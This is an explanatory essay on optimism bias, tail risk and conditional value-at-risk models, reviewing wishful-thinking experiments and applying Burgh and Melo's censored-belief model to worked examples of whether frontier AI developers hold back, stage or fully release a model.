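# Optimism bias, catastrophic risk and the release decisions of frontier AI developers: what conditional value-at-risk models explain

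## What are tail risk, skewness, optimism bias and conditional value-at-risk?

Optimism bias is the tendency to judge good outcomes more likely, or bad outcomes less likely, than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied it mostly in ordinary people thinking about divorce, illness and car accidents. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing one, they have to make a similar judgment, with far more at stake, about how likely it is to cause serious harm. Much of the worry is about tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that would do very great harm. The name comes from the thin tail of a probability graph, where the rare and extreme outcomes lie.

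The question is whether people who build frontier AI think catastrophe is less likely than the evidence warrants because they want it to be, and whether that leads them to choose riskier releases. For the answer to be yes, people at the developers must hold a biased belief about tail risk, the belief must change which release looks best to them, and the company must act on that belief. The company may well not act on it, because its people have different beliefs and unequal power, and a very optimistic researcher can have no say over what is released.

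### What a developer can choose

A deployment choice is a developer's decision to hold a model back, use it only internally, release it in stages or release it fully. Anthropic used the middle two options in 2026. Its August risk report disclosed a model called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE covered in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A Chinese technology article, 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), reports that the company had no current plan to release Model 2 but used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The same article describes how Anthropic handled an earlier model, Mythos. In April the company said it did not intend to release Mythos publicly. It then opened a limited-access programme named Project Glasswing, and later released Fable 5.

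By November the choice had become contentious inside the companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees doubt their firms can safely release their strongest models, and cited more than two dozen sources on the widening gap between AI power and human control. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That seems right as far as it goes, because a model that writes a company's code can do damage even if it has no outside customers.

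### Belief, motive, taste and speech

A developer can make a release that looks reckless from outside without being optimistic. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (Bortolotti, 2018) quotes a standard definition of optimism bias: a mistaken belief that bad outcomes are less likely to happen to oneself than is objectively warranted. Psychologists measure it on an absolute scale (someone underestimates their lifetime chance of a car accident) or against other people (someone who drives as well and as often as the average driver claims a much lower risk). Dispositional optimism, by contrast, is a stable trait of expecting the best, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire about general expectations. A chief executive with this trait may still have a realistic view of the chance of a disaster.

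Bortolotti also argues that an optimistically biased belief can be true, because the fault lies in how a person handles evidence, accepting good news and dismissing bad news. This distinction is important for rare events. If a release carries a 3% chance of disaster, no disaster follows 97 times in 100, whether the developer was careful or careless, so a year without one is weak evidence that the belief behind the launch was sound.

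Motivated reasoning, or reasoning influenced by the conclusion a person wants, is one possible cause of optimism bias. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished the wish to reach an accurate conclusion from the wish to reach a particular one. Both influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. A student who wants to do well may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may build a theory of why their personality suits them to academic work. Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can justify it in a way that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they do not notice how one-sided their search for that justification was.

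Optimism and motivated reasoning can each occur without the other. A person whose reputation depends on the danger being real has a motive to reason towards pessimism. An engineer who has watched a dozen launches go smoothly may expect the next one to go smoothly too, even without wanting it to. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s explained most of the early experiments in roughly that way. Some apparent optimism may instead be a statistical artefact. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) point out in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* that such artefacts can make unbiased answers look biased when researchers ask people to compare their own risk with the average person's.

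Economists use "wishful thinking" in a narrower sense, to mean choosing beliefs because they are pleasant to hold, at the expense of some accuracy. The prior is the set of undistorted probabilities from which the wishful belief departs. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2025) models a single wishful decision-maker and applies conditional value-at-risk to beliefs. Its prior can be an objective likelihood, a frequency drawn from similar past cases, or an expert's opinion. Because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to count, the prior has to rest largely on expert opinion, which makes it much harder to judge what the evidence warrants than it is for car accidents.

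Risk-seeking, by contrast, is a taste for gambles that a person can have even when they know the odds exactly. Economists represent it with a convex utility function, in which each extra unit of gain is worth more than the one before. In *Skewness seeking*, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2014) treat risk-seeking, optimism and the overweighting of small probabilities as rival explanations of why people like long shots. These explanations are hard to tell apart, and Burgh and Melo concede that choices alone cannot distinguish their wishful thinker from a maximiser of expected utility, because some altered utility function always yields the same choices without any false belief.

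Someone can understate a risk in public while judging it accurately in private. For example, an executive might correctly believe that the chance of disaster is 3% but tell a legislator that it is negligible. Reports like Mills's are useful here because they provide evidence of what employees believe, which a company's public statements may not reveal.

### Three options in numbers

The remaining terms are easiest to define with an example. The figures are invented and do not describe a real model. Each outcome is a score, in arbitrary units, that combines benefits and harms.

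A developer can hold a model back, which yields 0 for certain. A staged release yields +5 with probability 99% and −20 with probability 1%. A full release yields +40 with probability 10%, +4 with probability 87% and, as its tail risk, −300 with probability 3%.

The mean, or expected value, is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the staged release it is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 20 = 4.75. For the full release it is 4 + 3.48 − 9 = −1.52. Anyone who accepts these probabilities and cares only about the mean picks the staged release.

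The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root, which is in the original units. In the staged release, +5 is 0.25 above the mean and −20 is 24.75 below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by probability gives a variance of about 6.2 and a standard deviation of 2.5. For the full release, the standard deviation is 53.6, more than twenty times as large.

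Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing preserves the sign of each deviation and magnifies extremes, so skewness is positive when the long tail is on the gain side, as with a lottery ticket, and negative when it is on the loss side, as with both releases here.

| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness | Average of the worst 5% |
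|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Staged release | 4.75 | 2.5 | −9.8 | 0 |
| Full release | −1.52 | 53.6 | −5.1 | −178.4 |

In the skewness column, the staged release has the more negative figure, although its worst outcome is only a fifteenth as bad. Skewness describes the shape of a distribution, not its size. When there are only two possible outcomes, it depends only on their probabilities, so the staged release would still have a skewness of −9.8 if its bad outcome were −20,000 instead of −20. Its skewness is more negative mainly because its bad outcome is less likely, at 1% against 3%. A developer that chose releases by skewness alone would ignore how much harm a failure does.

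The example also shows how a mistaken belief can change a choice. Suppose someone shifts probability from −300 to +4 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Once they put the chance of −300 below about 0.94%, they calculate a higher mean for the full release than for the staged one. At 0.5%, their mean for the full release is 6.08. They don't think they are being reckless, because they are maximising the mean as a well-calibrated colleague would, only with too low a probability for −300. A gambler might make the same choice using the correct 3%, because they like having a chance at +40.

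### Averaging the worst outcomes, and the best

The α-quantile is the lowest outcome x for which the probability of a result at or below x is at least α. The full release has a 3% chance of −300, an 87% chance of +4 and a 10% chance of +40. Its 5% quantile is +4, because the probability of a result at or below −300 is 3%, while the probability of a result at or below +4 is 90%.

Banks use this idea under the name value-at-risk, or VaR. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines a portfolio's VaR at a given probability level as the lowest amount that losses will not exceed with that probability. The commonly used levels are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. At 0.95, the full release has a VaR of −4, which means a gain of 4. This figure does not reflect the possible loss of 300, and it would be the same if that loss were 300,000.

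Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) fixes this by averaging the losses beyond the threshold. Rockafellar and Uryasev, applied mathematicians working on investment portfolios, published an efficient way to compute and minimise CVaR in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000, though averages of this kind already existed. Their method takes a threshold t and adds the average amount by which losses exceed t (counting smaller losses as zero), divided by the share of worst outcomes under study. The CVaR is the smallest value of this sum over all choices of t. For the full release at the 5% share, the smallest value occurs at t = −4, where the sum is −4 + (0.03 × 304) / 0.05 = 178.4. The example records losses as negative numbers, so the CVaR on its scale is −178.4.

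Direct counting gives the same answer. The worst 5% of the probability consists of the whole 3% at −300 and 2 of the 87 percentage points at +4:

(0.03 × −300 + 0.02 × 4) / 0.05 = −178.4

The awkward step is splitting the block of probability at +4. Averaging every outcome at or below the 5% quantile would include all 87 points and give about −6, while averaging only the outcomes strictly below it would give −300. The original paper assumed smooth distributions, where this problem does not arise. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers distributions with blocks like this one. The result also depends heavily on the share of outcomes averaged. For the full release, it is −87.2 over the worst 10% and −300 over the worst 1%. For the staged release, the worst 5% averages 0, since one percentage point at −20 cancels four at +5.

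Downside CVaR is this risk manager's version, the average of a stated worst share of outcomes. Royset (2022) reports in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* that mathematicians adopted a neutral name for the underlying quantity, the superquantile, to free the concept from financial vocabulary. Royset's survey also shows that one superquantile can express two different attitudes. "Mr. Averse" trusts the probabilities and dislikes bad outcomes, so he averages the worst share. "Ms. Ambiguous" has no such dislike but distrusts the probabilities, so she takes a plain mean under the most pessimistic distribution within a fixed limit. For a 5% share, the limit lets her multiply any probability by up to 20. For the full release, she therefore raises the chance of −300 from 3% to 60% and leaves 40% on +4. Her mean is −178.4, the same as his average.

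Wishful thinking turns Ms. Ambiguous's procedure upside down. The decision-maker in Burgh and Melo's model may also rescale the probabilities within a limit, but does so in favour of the best outcomes, and ends up maximising the upper superquantile: the average of the best (1 − α) share. In symbols, with Q(θ) for the θ-quantile,

upper superquantile = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ Q(θ) dθ, for θ from α to 1.

Here α is the degree of optimism, the share of worst outcomes that the decision-maker treats as impossible. At α = 0 the formula returns the ordinary mean. At α = 0.5 only the better half of the full release's outcomes counts, made up of 10 percentage points of probability at +40 and 40 at +4, for an average of 11.2. Burgh and Melo note in a footnote that portfolio theorists call their value function CVaR. The formula is the same, but the shared name can be confusing because risk managers apply it to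 losses, while a wishful thinker applies it to gains.

Burgh and Melo borrow an example from Royset in which two decisions have the same mean, −1/3, and the same standard deviation, but different upper tails. Standard deviation counts deviations above and below the mean equally, so it can miss this difference. The highest fifth of outcomes averages 0.404 under one decision and 0.230 under the other. Royset treats the outcomes as losses, so a cautious person chooses the decision with 0.230. Burgh and Melo treat the same figures as utilities, so their wishful thinker chooses the one with 0.404.

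## Do people judge outcomes likelier because they want them, and does that hold for rare disasters?

Burgh and Melo's wishful thinker treats the worst outcomes as impossible. Psychologists and experimental economists have argued since about 1980 over whether real people do anything similar. The best experiments find that people do judge outcomes likelier because they want them, mostly when the evidence is hard to interpret. The evidence that they do this for rare disasters is much weaker. The cleanest tests used mild harms that occurred often, and the most famous finding, which did concern rare harms, may be largely a statistical artefact.

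### Comparing yourself with the average

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. Overall, they rated their chances above average for good events, such as owning a home, and below average for bad ones, such as divorce. The students as a group cannot be safer than their own average, so unbiased answers should average out to zero difference. Many later studies copied the method, usually with a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely).

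Harris and Hahn (2011), in a paper also called *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that the answers need not average out to zero even if nobody is biased. Harris and colleagues later explained why with the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK develop. Imagine people who know their own future. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% know they will not, and modestly circle −1. The average answer is

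0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would read this as optimism, although every answer is correct. The answers would average zero only if the unlucky few marked a number more than fifteen times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at 3.

A longer scale would not fully solve the problem, because small samples tend to miss rare cases. A random sample of 100 people has a 44% chance of containing fewer than six future patients and a 39% chance of containing more than six. If the sample contains only five, the average in the example falls to −0.80.

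A third effect arises because real people do not know their future and have to estimate their risk. Random errors push estimates of a rare risk upwards, because a true risk of 6% leaves far more room for error above it than below. Suppose everyone believes the average risk is 15%, and 80% of future patients have a family history of the disease, against 20% of other people. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, someone with a family history should estimate their own risk at 41% and someone without one at 4%. Only 24% of people have a family history, because the disease is rarer than everyone thinks, so the personal estimates average 13%. People look optimistic because this is below the 15% they assign to the average person, but they are still too pessimistic compared with the true risk of 6%.

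All three effects get stronger as the event gets rarer. They make unbiased people look optimistic about rare bad events but pessimistic about rare good ones, whereas real optimists should not look pessimistic about good events. Harris and colleagues tested this on 102 female undergraduates at Cardiff, using 40 events taken mostly from Weinstein's list but with rarer good ones, such as living past 90 instead of past 80. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students averaged −0.32 for bad events, which looks like optimism, and −0.46 for good events, which looks like pessimism. How common the students thought an event was accounted for 58% of the variation between events, and their desire for the event explained no additional variation.

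Some psychologists attribute the same pattern to egocentrism. They argue that people notice they are unlikely to be sued or to catch a rare disease, but give too little weight to the fact that everyone else is unlikely to as well. That would be an error, but it wouldn't be caused by wanting a good outcome.

The 2013 review *Taking stock of unrealistic optimism* offers a fair defence of the research. It separates four ways of measuring the bias and argues that the statistical criticism applies mainly to one of them, which compares a whole group with its own average. Absolute measures avoid this criticism, but they need an objective risk to compare beliefs with, which an unprecedented catastrophe lacks. The comparative method does not need an objective risk, but it produces the most false optimism for rare and harmful events, the kind that matter here.

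### Learning from good and bad news

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) instead studied how people revise their beliefs. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, describe the task. A participant estimates their lifetime chance of each of 80 unpleasant events, sees how common each event is among people like them, and then estimates again. A published figure lower than the first estimate counts as good news, and a higher one as bad news. Studies using this task have repeatedly found that people move further towards the figure after good news than after bad news. Someone who does this many times will end up too optimistic about their future, even if their view was sound at the start.

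Garrett and Sharot's paper replies to three objections from Shah and colleagues (2016). One is that the task can misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a man thinks his own chance of being robbed is 10% and that the chance for people like him is 40%. He then learns that the figure for people like him is 30%. This is good news to him, but the experiment records it as bad because 30% is higher than his own 10%. Garrett and Sharot answer that two earlier studies had asked for both estimates and re-sorted the trials accordingly, and the bias remained.

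The next objection is that a rational person can update more on good news than on bad. Suppose two people both have reason to think they are safer than average, strong enough to multiply their odds by 0.7. One believes the average risk is 50% and the other believes it is 10%. Both then learn that it is 30%, so each was wrong by 20 percentage points. Under Bayes' rule, the first should lower their estimate of their own risk by 18 points, from 41% to 23%, and the second should raise theirs by 16, from 7% to 23%. The response to good news is larger even though desire plays no part in it. If the multiplier is 1, both estimates move by 20 points, and if it is above 1, the response to bad news is larger.

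So it matters what multipliers people actually use. Shah and colleagues' simulated people had an average multiplier of 0.70. Garrett and Sharot reanalysed data from 32 real participants and found an average of 1.12, not statistically distinguishable from 1. Data from a separate group gave 1.55. The same 32 participants fell further short of the rational update after bad news than after good, by a little under half a standard deviation. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, though the sample is small.

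Shah and colleagues also reported that people learned more from bad news than from good news about pleasant events, a result expected from a statistical artefact but not from optimism. Garrett and Sharot attributed this result to the choice of events. Most of the events had low published probabilities, which leaves more room to overestimate than to underestimate. When they gave the same lists to a computer program that guessed at random, its guesses also showed apparent optimism about unpleasant events and pessimism about pleasant ones in all 1,000 simulated experiments. They then ran a new study of everyday events over the coming month, with probabilities centred on 50%, and found optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

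That defence makes the evidence less useful for studying catastrophes. If lists of rare harms make random guessing look optimistic, a sound test has to use events of moderate frequency or correct for the size of people's initial errors. The usual answer scale runs from 3% to 77%, so it excludes events with a probability of 1% or less.

Burton and colleagues (2022) reported, from four experiments, that people revise their estimates further downwards than upwards even for neutral events, which nobody cares about either way. If so, apparent optimism about bad events could be a general habit of revising downwards. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tried to reproduce the result with 100 participants and events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and found no difference between the two directions. They also argue that Burton and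 colleagues' own data fail to support the claim. That seems too strong, because one of the four supplementary measures in their table shows an effect in three of the four experiments and clearly in the pooled data. The other three show an effect only in the first experiment and narrowly miss significance in the pooled data.

Even if the bias in updating is real, it may not extend to disasters that strike everyone. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (2014), Garrett and Sharot compared beliefs about one's own risk with beliefs about how common a harm is in the population. The bias was robust for personal risk. People also updated unequally to good and bad news about the population, but their prior beliefs could explain this. A catastrophe that follows a model's release is closer to a population risk than to one person's risk of burglary, although the people who release the model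 have a personal interest in the answer.

Climate change is a closer comparison, because people share the harm and cannot yet observe it in full. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (Kube, Huhn and Menzel, 2025) reports that people given climate forecasts updated their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. The effect was small, and a second study with a smaller sample did not find it. In the first study, people with a stronger bias reported less environmentally friendly behaviour four weeks later, which would suggest that the bias affects what people do, but the second study did not find that link either.

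### Paying people to be right

Economists can avoid much of this dispute by randomly assigning who gains and who loses money from an outcome. If both groups see the same evidence, any systematic difference in their beliefs must come from those financial stakes.

*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) tested this with 145 Oxford students, who looked at charts of past prices, presented as wheat prices, and predicted the price at a later date. Half were "Farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and half were "Bakers", who earned more if it was low. Everyone also received a bonus for accuracy. This gave cautious students a reason to lean the other way, since a Farmer who predicted a low price would collect the bonus when his other earnings were low. Farmers nevertheless predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. That figure excludes 13 students who admitted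 to shading their predictions on purpose, and the gap is £390 with them included.

The gap was larger when the chart was harder to read. It was £635 for the half of the charts that students felt less sure about and £269 for the rest. This fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, because people can justify more predictions from a confusing chart than from a clear one. But a bigger accuracy bonus did not shrink the gap. It was £298 when the maximum bonus was £1 and £645 when it was £5, an increase that could easily be chance. The result counts against theories in which people choose how far to deceive themselves by weighing the pleasure of a belief against the harm from being wrong. In the best known of these, Brunnermeier and Parker's "optimal expectations", a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth.

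Threats seem to produce stronger effects than prizes. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments with 1,116 people. On each trial, participants saw a pattern and identified which of two kinds it was, such as stripes tilting left or right. One kind was dangerous because it carried a one in three chance of a mild electric shock or a loss of money within about eight seconds. Participants' answers didn't change the danger, so they did best by being accurate. A wishful thinker would miss the dangerous pattern more often than the harmless one.

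| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | One set of tilted stripes | Electric shock | 3.7 points |
| 2 | 221 | One set of tilted stripes | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.7 points |
| 3 | 426 | A sequence of eight sets of stripes | Losing £1 | 4.4 points |
| 4 | 409 | Mostly red or mostly blue dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |

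Participants averaged 78.0% accuracy on harmless patterns and 69.7% on dangerous ones. Since guessing gets half of the answers right, the threat reduced their above-chance accuracy by almost a third. The gap widened in all four experiments when the patterns were harder to tell apart.

Engelmann and colleagues included trials with no threat to check whether fear simply makes people worse at the task. In the second experiment, people got 71.2% of those trials right, against 60.3% for dangerous patterns and 77.0% for harmless ones. They did better on harmless patterns than when nothing was at stake, which a leaning towards the comforting answer would explain but fear alone would not.

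Paying more for accuracy again did little to reduce the bias. The bonus rose from €1 to €20 in the first experiment and from 5p to £10 in the last two. People took longer to answer and, when asked, reported concentrating harder, but on average the bias stayed the same. The exception was in the fourth experiment, where participants could find the answer by counting the dots. About 38% said they sometimes did, and these people became more accurate and less wishful with the larger bonus. High stakes therefore seem to help when they lead people to collect better evidence, but not when there is no more evidence to collect.

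Other experiments with payment have found less optimism. Engelmann and colleagues report that Coutts (2019) found excessive optimism in only one of three estimation tasks, and that Barron (2021) found no difference between good and bad news when people revised their chances of winning a prize. They also cite a review in which people overestimated the chance of drawing a winning card but showed no such bias in related tasks. These studies mostly concern gains. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that possible losses affect beliefs more than possible gains because people care more about them. That would explain the pattern, but none of the experiments discussed here compares gains with losses directly.

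People may also act as if an outcome they want is likelier without believing that it is. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, judged that earlier research gave weak evidence that people overestimate the chance of events they want, but strong evidence that they bet more heavily on them. In two experimental markets, other traders took those bets as a sign of good information and changed their own beliefs. An observer who infers beliefs from behaviour can therefore overestimate others' optimism and become more optimistic as a result.

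### Does the bias grow with the harm?

A shock to the wrist is much milder than a catastrophe, so to reason from one to the other, it helps to know whether wishful thinking gets stronger as the feared outcome gets worse.

Mayraz has a model in which it does. Called Priors and Desires, it multiplies the undistorted probability of each outcome by a factor that depends on its payoff, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

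wishful probability ∝ undistorted probability × e^(ψ × payoff)

ψ (psi) measures how optimistic the person is. It is zero for a realist, positive for an optimist and negative for a pessimist. The payoff is what the person already stands to gain or lose. Someone who has already committed to the full release in the three-option example faces a 3% chance of −300. With ψ at 0.005, their belief in that outcome falls to about 0.7%. If the payoff were −600 instead, it would fall to about 0.15%, so on this account people discount the worst disasters most.

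There is little evidence for that scaling. Mayraz halved the stakes in two sessions, and the gap between Farmers and Bakers roughly halved, from £495 to £260, but the sample was too small to rule out no change. Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10p to £5. Participants reported more anxiety, and the bias rose by about 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Harris and colleagues, by contrast, found no measurable optimism in a study of 95 people. Participants looked at a grid of black and white squares representing hospital beds, where black meant contaminated with an often fatal infection. Some estimated their own chance of getting a contaminated bed, and others estimated the chance for a student named Sarah. Optimism would have made people's estimates for themselves lower than the estimates for Sarah. When 5% of the beds were contaminated, the data were 11 times more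 likely if there was no optimism than if there was.

In another study, one of the few to describe a catastrophe, they asked 389 Americans to picture a container falling at random on a map crossed by underground water channels. For some, the container held a poison that would kill thousands of people if it reached the water supply, and for others, a substance that would make the water taste very slightly different. A second scenario used dice, with either $100 or nothing at stake. Across the two scenarios, people gave higher probabilities when the outcome was bad, and it made no clear difference whether they or someone else would suffer it. Two further studies put £5 of real money at risk and again found no optimism.

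These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore the worst outcomes. They do not refute Engelmann and colleagues, though, because the tasks leave different amounts of room for interpretation. Anyone can see roughly how many squares in a grid are black. In a later version of *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2013) sets such cases aside from the start, on the ground that hardly anyone believes a coin will land on heads because they have money on it. A developer judging how likely a new model is to cause a disaster cannot observe the probability so directly.

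There is also some evidence that optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes more than they underestimate the chance of bad ones. In the 2014 study *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, people learned which abstract shapes came with a reward. Those who scored as optimists on a questionnaire overestimated the chance of reward from a shape whose record was uncertain, and the difference disappeared as the uncertainty fell. There was no similar effect for losses. If that holds more widely, an optimistic developer might overestimate the 10% chance of +40 while judging the 3% chance of −300 about right.

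### Real risks, and never having seen a disaster

Studies outside the laboratory involve more serious harms. Engelmann and colleagues cite Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2021) as evidence that people more exposed to Covid-19 at work became more optimistic about their risk of infection. They also describe research in which people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, were optimistic about their health and reluctant to take the test. Both findings fit the idea that people talk themselves out of a fear they can do little about. But as Engelmann and colleagues point out, researchers can rarely identify the motive from field data. In another Covid study, people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop played down the risk to others but not to themselves, which looks more like an attempt to justify the visit than to ease their own fear.

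People can underrate a rare danger simply because it has not yet happened to them. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) gave some participants the written odds of two gambles and let others learn about the gambles by pressing buttons and watching the payoffs. People who read the odds chose as if the rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, while those who sampled the payoffs chose as if the rare outcomes were less likely.

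Much of the reason is the same sampling problem that Harris and Hahn identified in surveys. Suppose something goes badly wrong in 3% of launches, and a group of engineers have each independently watched 20 launches. About 54% of them will have seen no failure, and may reasonably feel that the danger is remote. Another 34% will have seen one, which suggests a rate of 5%, and the remaining 12% will have seen two or more. The average failure rate they have seen is still 3%, so the engineers as a group are not biased. But if they vote, those who have never seen a failure will outvote the rest.

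Wishful thinking and inexperience can both lead to the same complacent belief, but their effects differ in other ways. Inexperience affects people equally whether or not they have a stake in the outcome. It also makes them underrate rare successes, which wishful thinkers would overrate. The error it causes should shrink after one failure or a credible written estimate, because either supplies the missing information. Inexperience cannot explain the bias that Mayraz found, because Farmers and Bakers saw the same charts.

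No one has experienced an AI catastrophe. This inexperience could make both the industry and the public too relaxed about the risk. But it does not explain well why people inside a company would judge the risk differently from people outside it, unless the insiders are reassured by the many smooth launches they have watched.

### When there is no track record

Ambiguous evidence is the best supported of the conditions that might encourage wishful thinking. Mayraz found a larger bias with harder charts, and Engelmann and colleagues found the same with three kinds of visual task. Randomly assigning people a personal stake also shifts their beliefs, but nobody has shown convincingly that a larger stake shifts them further.

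None of these experiments varied the speed of feedback, so they don't directly test the common view that slow feedback also helps wishful thinking last by delaying correction. In Engelmann and colleagues' studies, participants who reported a harmless pattern and then lost money knew within seconds that they had been wrong. The bias was no smaller on the next trial, and in three of the four experiments it did not fade as the trials went on. Quick correction may therefore reduce the bias less than the common view suggests.

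An event with no track record is more ambiguous than any chart or set of stripes. Mayraz suggests judging how much room there is for wishful thinking by how far informed experts disagree, since lasting disagreement is a sign of uncertainty that effort cannot remove. Experts disagree widely about AI catastrophe, so by that test it leaves a great deal of room. In the dot-counting experiment, larger rewards for accuracy reduced the bias only among people who were able to count the dots. A developer can run more tests on a model, but these can't substitute for a count of past catastrophes, so stronger incentives to be accurate may not reduce its bias.

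Ambiguity also lets people who want the danger to be real judge it more likely. Some of Engelmann and colleagues' participants consistently erred in the fearful direction, and a person's tendency in one half of the trials predicted their tendency in the other half fairly well. So we can infer little about a particular chief executive or safety researcher from a laboratory average.

The larger difficulty is that participants in these experiments were judging something close to an even bet, since a dangerous pattern appeared on a large share of trials and did harm a third of the time. To prefer the full release in the three-option example, a developer has to divide the correct odds of disaster by a little more than three. Participants who misread a faint set of stripes may well have shifted their odds by that much, but none of these studies measured whether people do the same when the probability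 is already small and the harm is enormous and falls on everyone.

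## How does a conditional value-at-risk model turn wishful beliefs into choices?

Whether a biased belief changes a release decision depends on the size of the bias and the developer's other options. Burgh and Melo model this relationship with one adjustable number, the degree of optimism α. Given the prior and α, simple arithmetic gives what the decision-maker believes about each option and which one she picks.

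### Choosing the most pleasant belief

The model starts from the idea that people enjoy expecting good things. It builds on Caplin and Leahy (2019), a paper also called *Wishful Thinking*, in which people get utility from their beliefs and therefore interpret information optimistically. In Burgh and Melo's model, the decision-maker adopts, for each action, the belief that makes it look best, allowing for a penalty for departing from the prior. She then takes the action that looks best when each is judged under the belief she adopted for it.

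In symbols, u(a, ω) is the utility of action a if the world turns out to be in state ω, f is the prior, and g is the belief she adopts. She chooses a and g to maximise

E_g[u(a, ω)] − δ × C(g, f)

Here E_g is the mean under the belief g, C is the penalty for departing from the prior f, and δ is the weight she gives that penalty. C is zero if the ratio g/f lies between 0 and 1/(1−α) in every state, and infinite otherwise. Because C is always zero or infinite, δ has no effect. She can lower the probability of any state, even to zero, but she cannot raise it above 1/(1−α) times its prior value.

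For the full release with α at 2%, she can multiply the prior probability of any outcome by at most 1/0.98, or about 1.02. She raises the probability of the best outcome, +40, as far as she can, from 10% to 10.2%, and then does the same for +4, from 87% to 88.8%. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the probability of −300 falls from 3% to 1.0%. Any other permitted belief would shift probability from a better outcome to a worse one. Her mean for the full release is now 4.57, compared with −1.52 under the prior.

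The same reasoning works for any action. She removes probability from the worst outcomes first until she has removed a total share α, then scales up the rest by 1/(1−α). Burgh and Melo call this censorship and the result a censored belief. The mean of the censored belief is the upper superquantile, so she picks the action with the highest upper superquantile.

Their formulas assume a smooth distribution. When the cut falls inside a block of probability, she has to split the block, as with downside CVaR. Royset's rule is to subtract α from the cumulative probability, replace negative results with zero, and divide by 1−α.

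Burgh and Melo also show that she can find an action's value without searching through beliefs at all:

V(a) = minimum over λ of { λ + E_f[max(u(a, ω) − λ, 0)] / (1 − α) }

It may seem odd that someone who is maximising ends up with a minimum. The reason is that every number λ gives a ceiling on what a permitted belief can deliver. The mean under g is at most λ plus the average amount by which outcomes exceed λ (counting shortfalls as zero). Under g, that average is at most 1/(1−α) times its size under the prior. The censored belief reaches the lowest of these ceilings, which occurs when λ is the α-quantile. For the full release at α = 2%, setting λ to −300 gives

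−300 + (0.10 × 340 + 0.87 × 304) / 0.98 = 4.57

whereas setting λ to 4 gives a higher ceiling of 7.67. Rockafellar and Uryasev use the same expression for losses. A bank looks for the portfolio that makes it smallest, and a wishful thinker looks for the action that makes it largest.

As α approaches 0, the limit approaches 1 and she can no longer alter the prior, so she maximises ordinary expected utility. As α approaches 1, she can put nearly all the probability on the best outcome, so she compares only best cases: 40 for the full release, 5 for the staged release and 0 for holding back. Between these extremes, the value of an action never falls as α rises. It rises at the rate E_f[max(u − λ, 0)] / (1−α)², with λ at the α-quantile. (The corollary for this rate omits the square, but Burgh and Melo include it in a later proof.) Until α reaches 3%, each percentage point of optimism adds about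 3 to the value of the full release, almost all of it from taking probability away from the disaster. Just after that, each point adds about 0.04.

### From a degree of optimism to a release

The table applies the model to the developer's choice. Holding back is worth 0 at every degree of optimism.

| Degree of optimism (α) | Believed chance of −300 | Value of full release | Value of staged release | Choice |
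|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | −1.52 | 4.75 | Staged |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.49 | 5 | Staged |
| 2% | 1.0% | 4.57 | 5 | Staged |
| 3% | 0 | 7.71 | 5 | Full |

Her choice changes at an α of about 2.1%, where she believes the chance of disaster is about 0.9%. This α is slightly higher than it would be if she valued the staged release at its true mean, because she is wishful about that option too. Once α reaches 1%, she ignores its 1% chance of −20 and counts it as a certain +5.

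How much optimism it takes to flip her decision depends heavily on her options. If she could only hold the model back or release it fully, an α of 0.5% would be enough to make her release it, and she would still put the chance of disaster at 2.5%. When she can also choose a staged release, it takes about four times as much optimism to lead her to a full release. A slightly biased developer who would behave badly in a yes-or-no decision may therefore behave well when she has a good cautious alternative.

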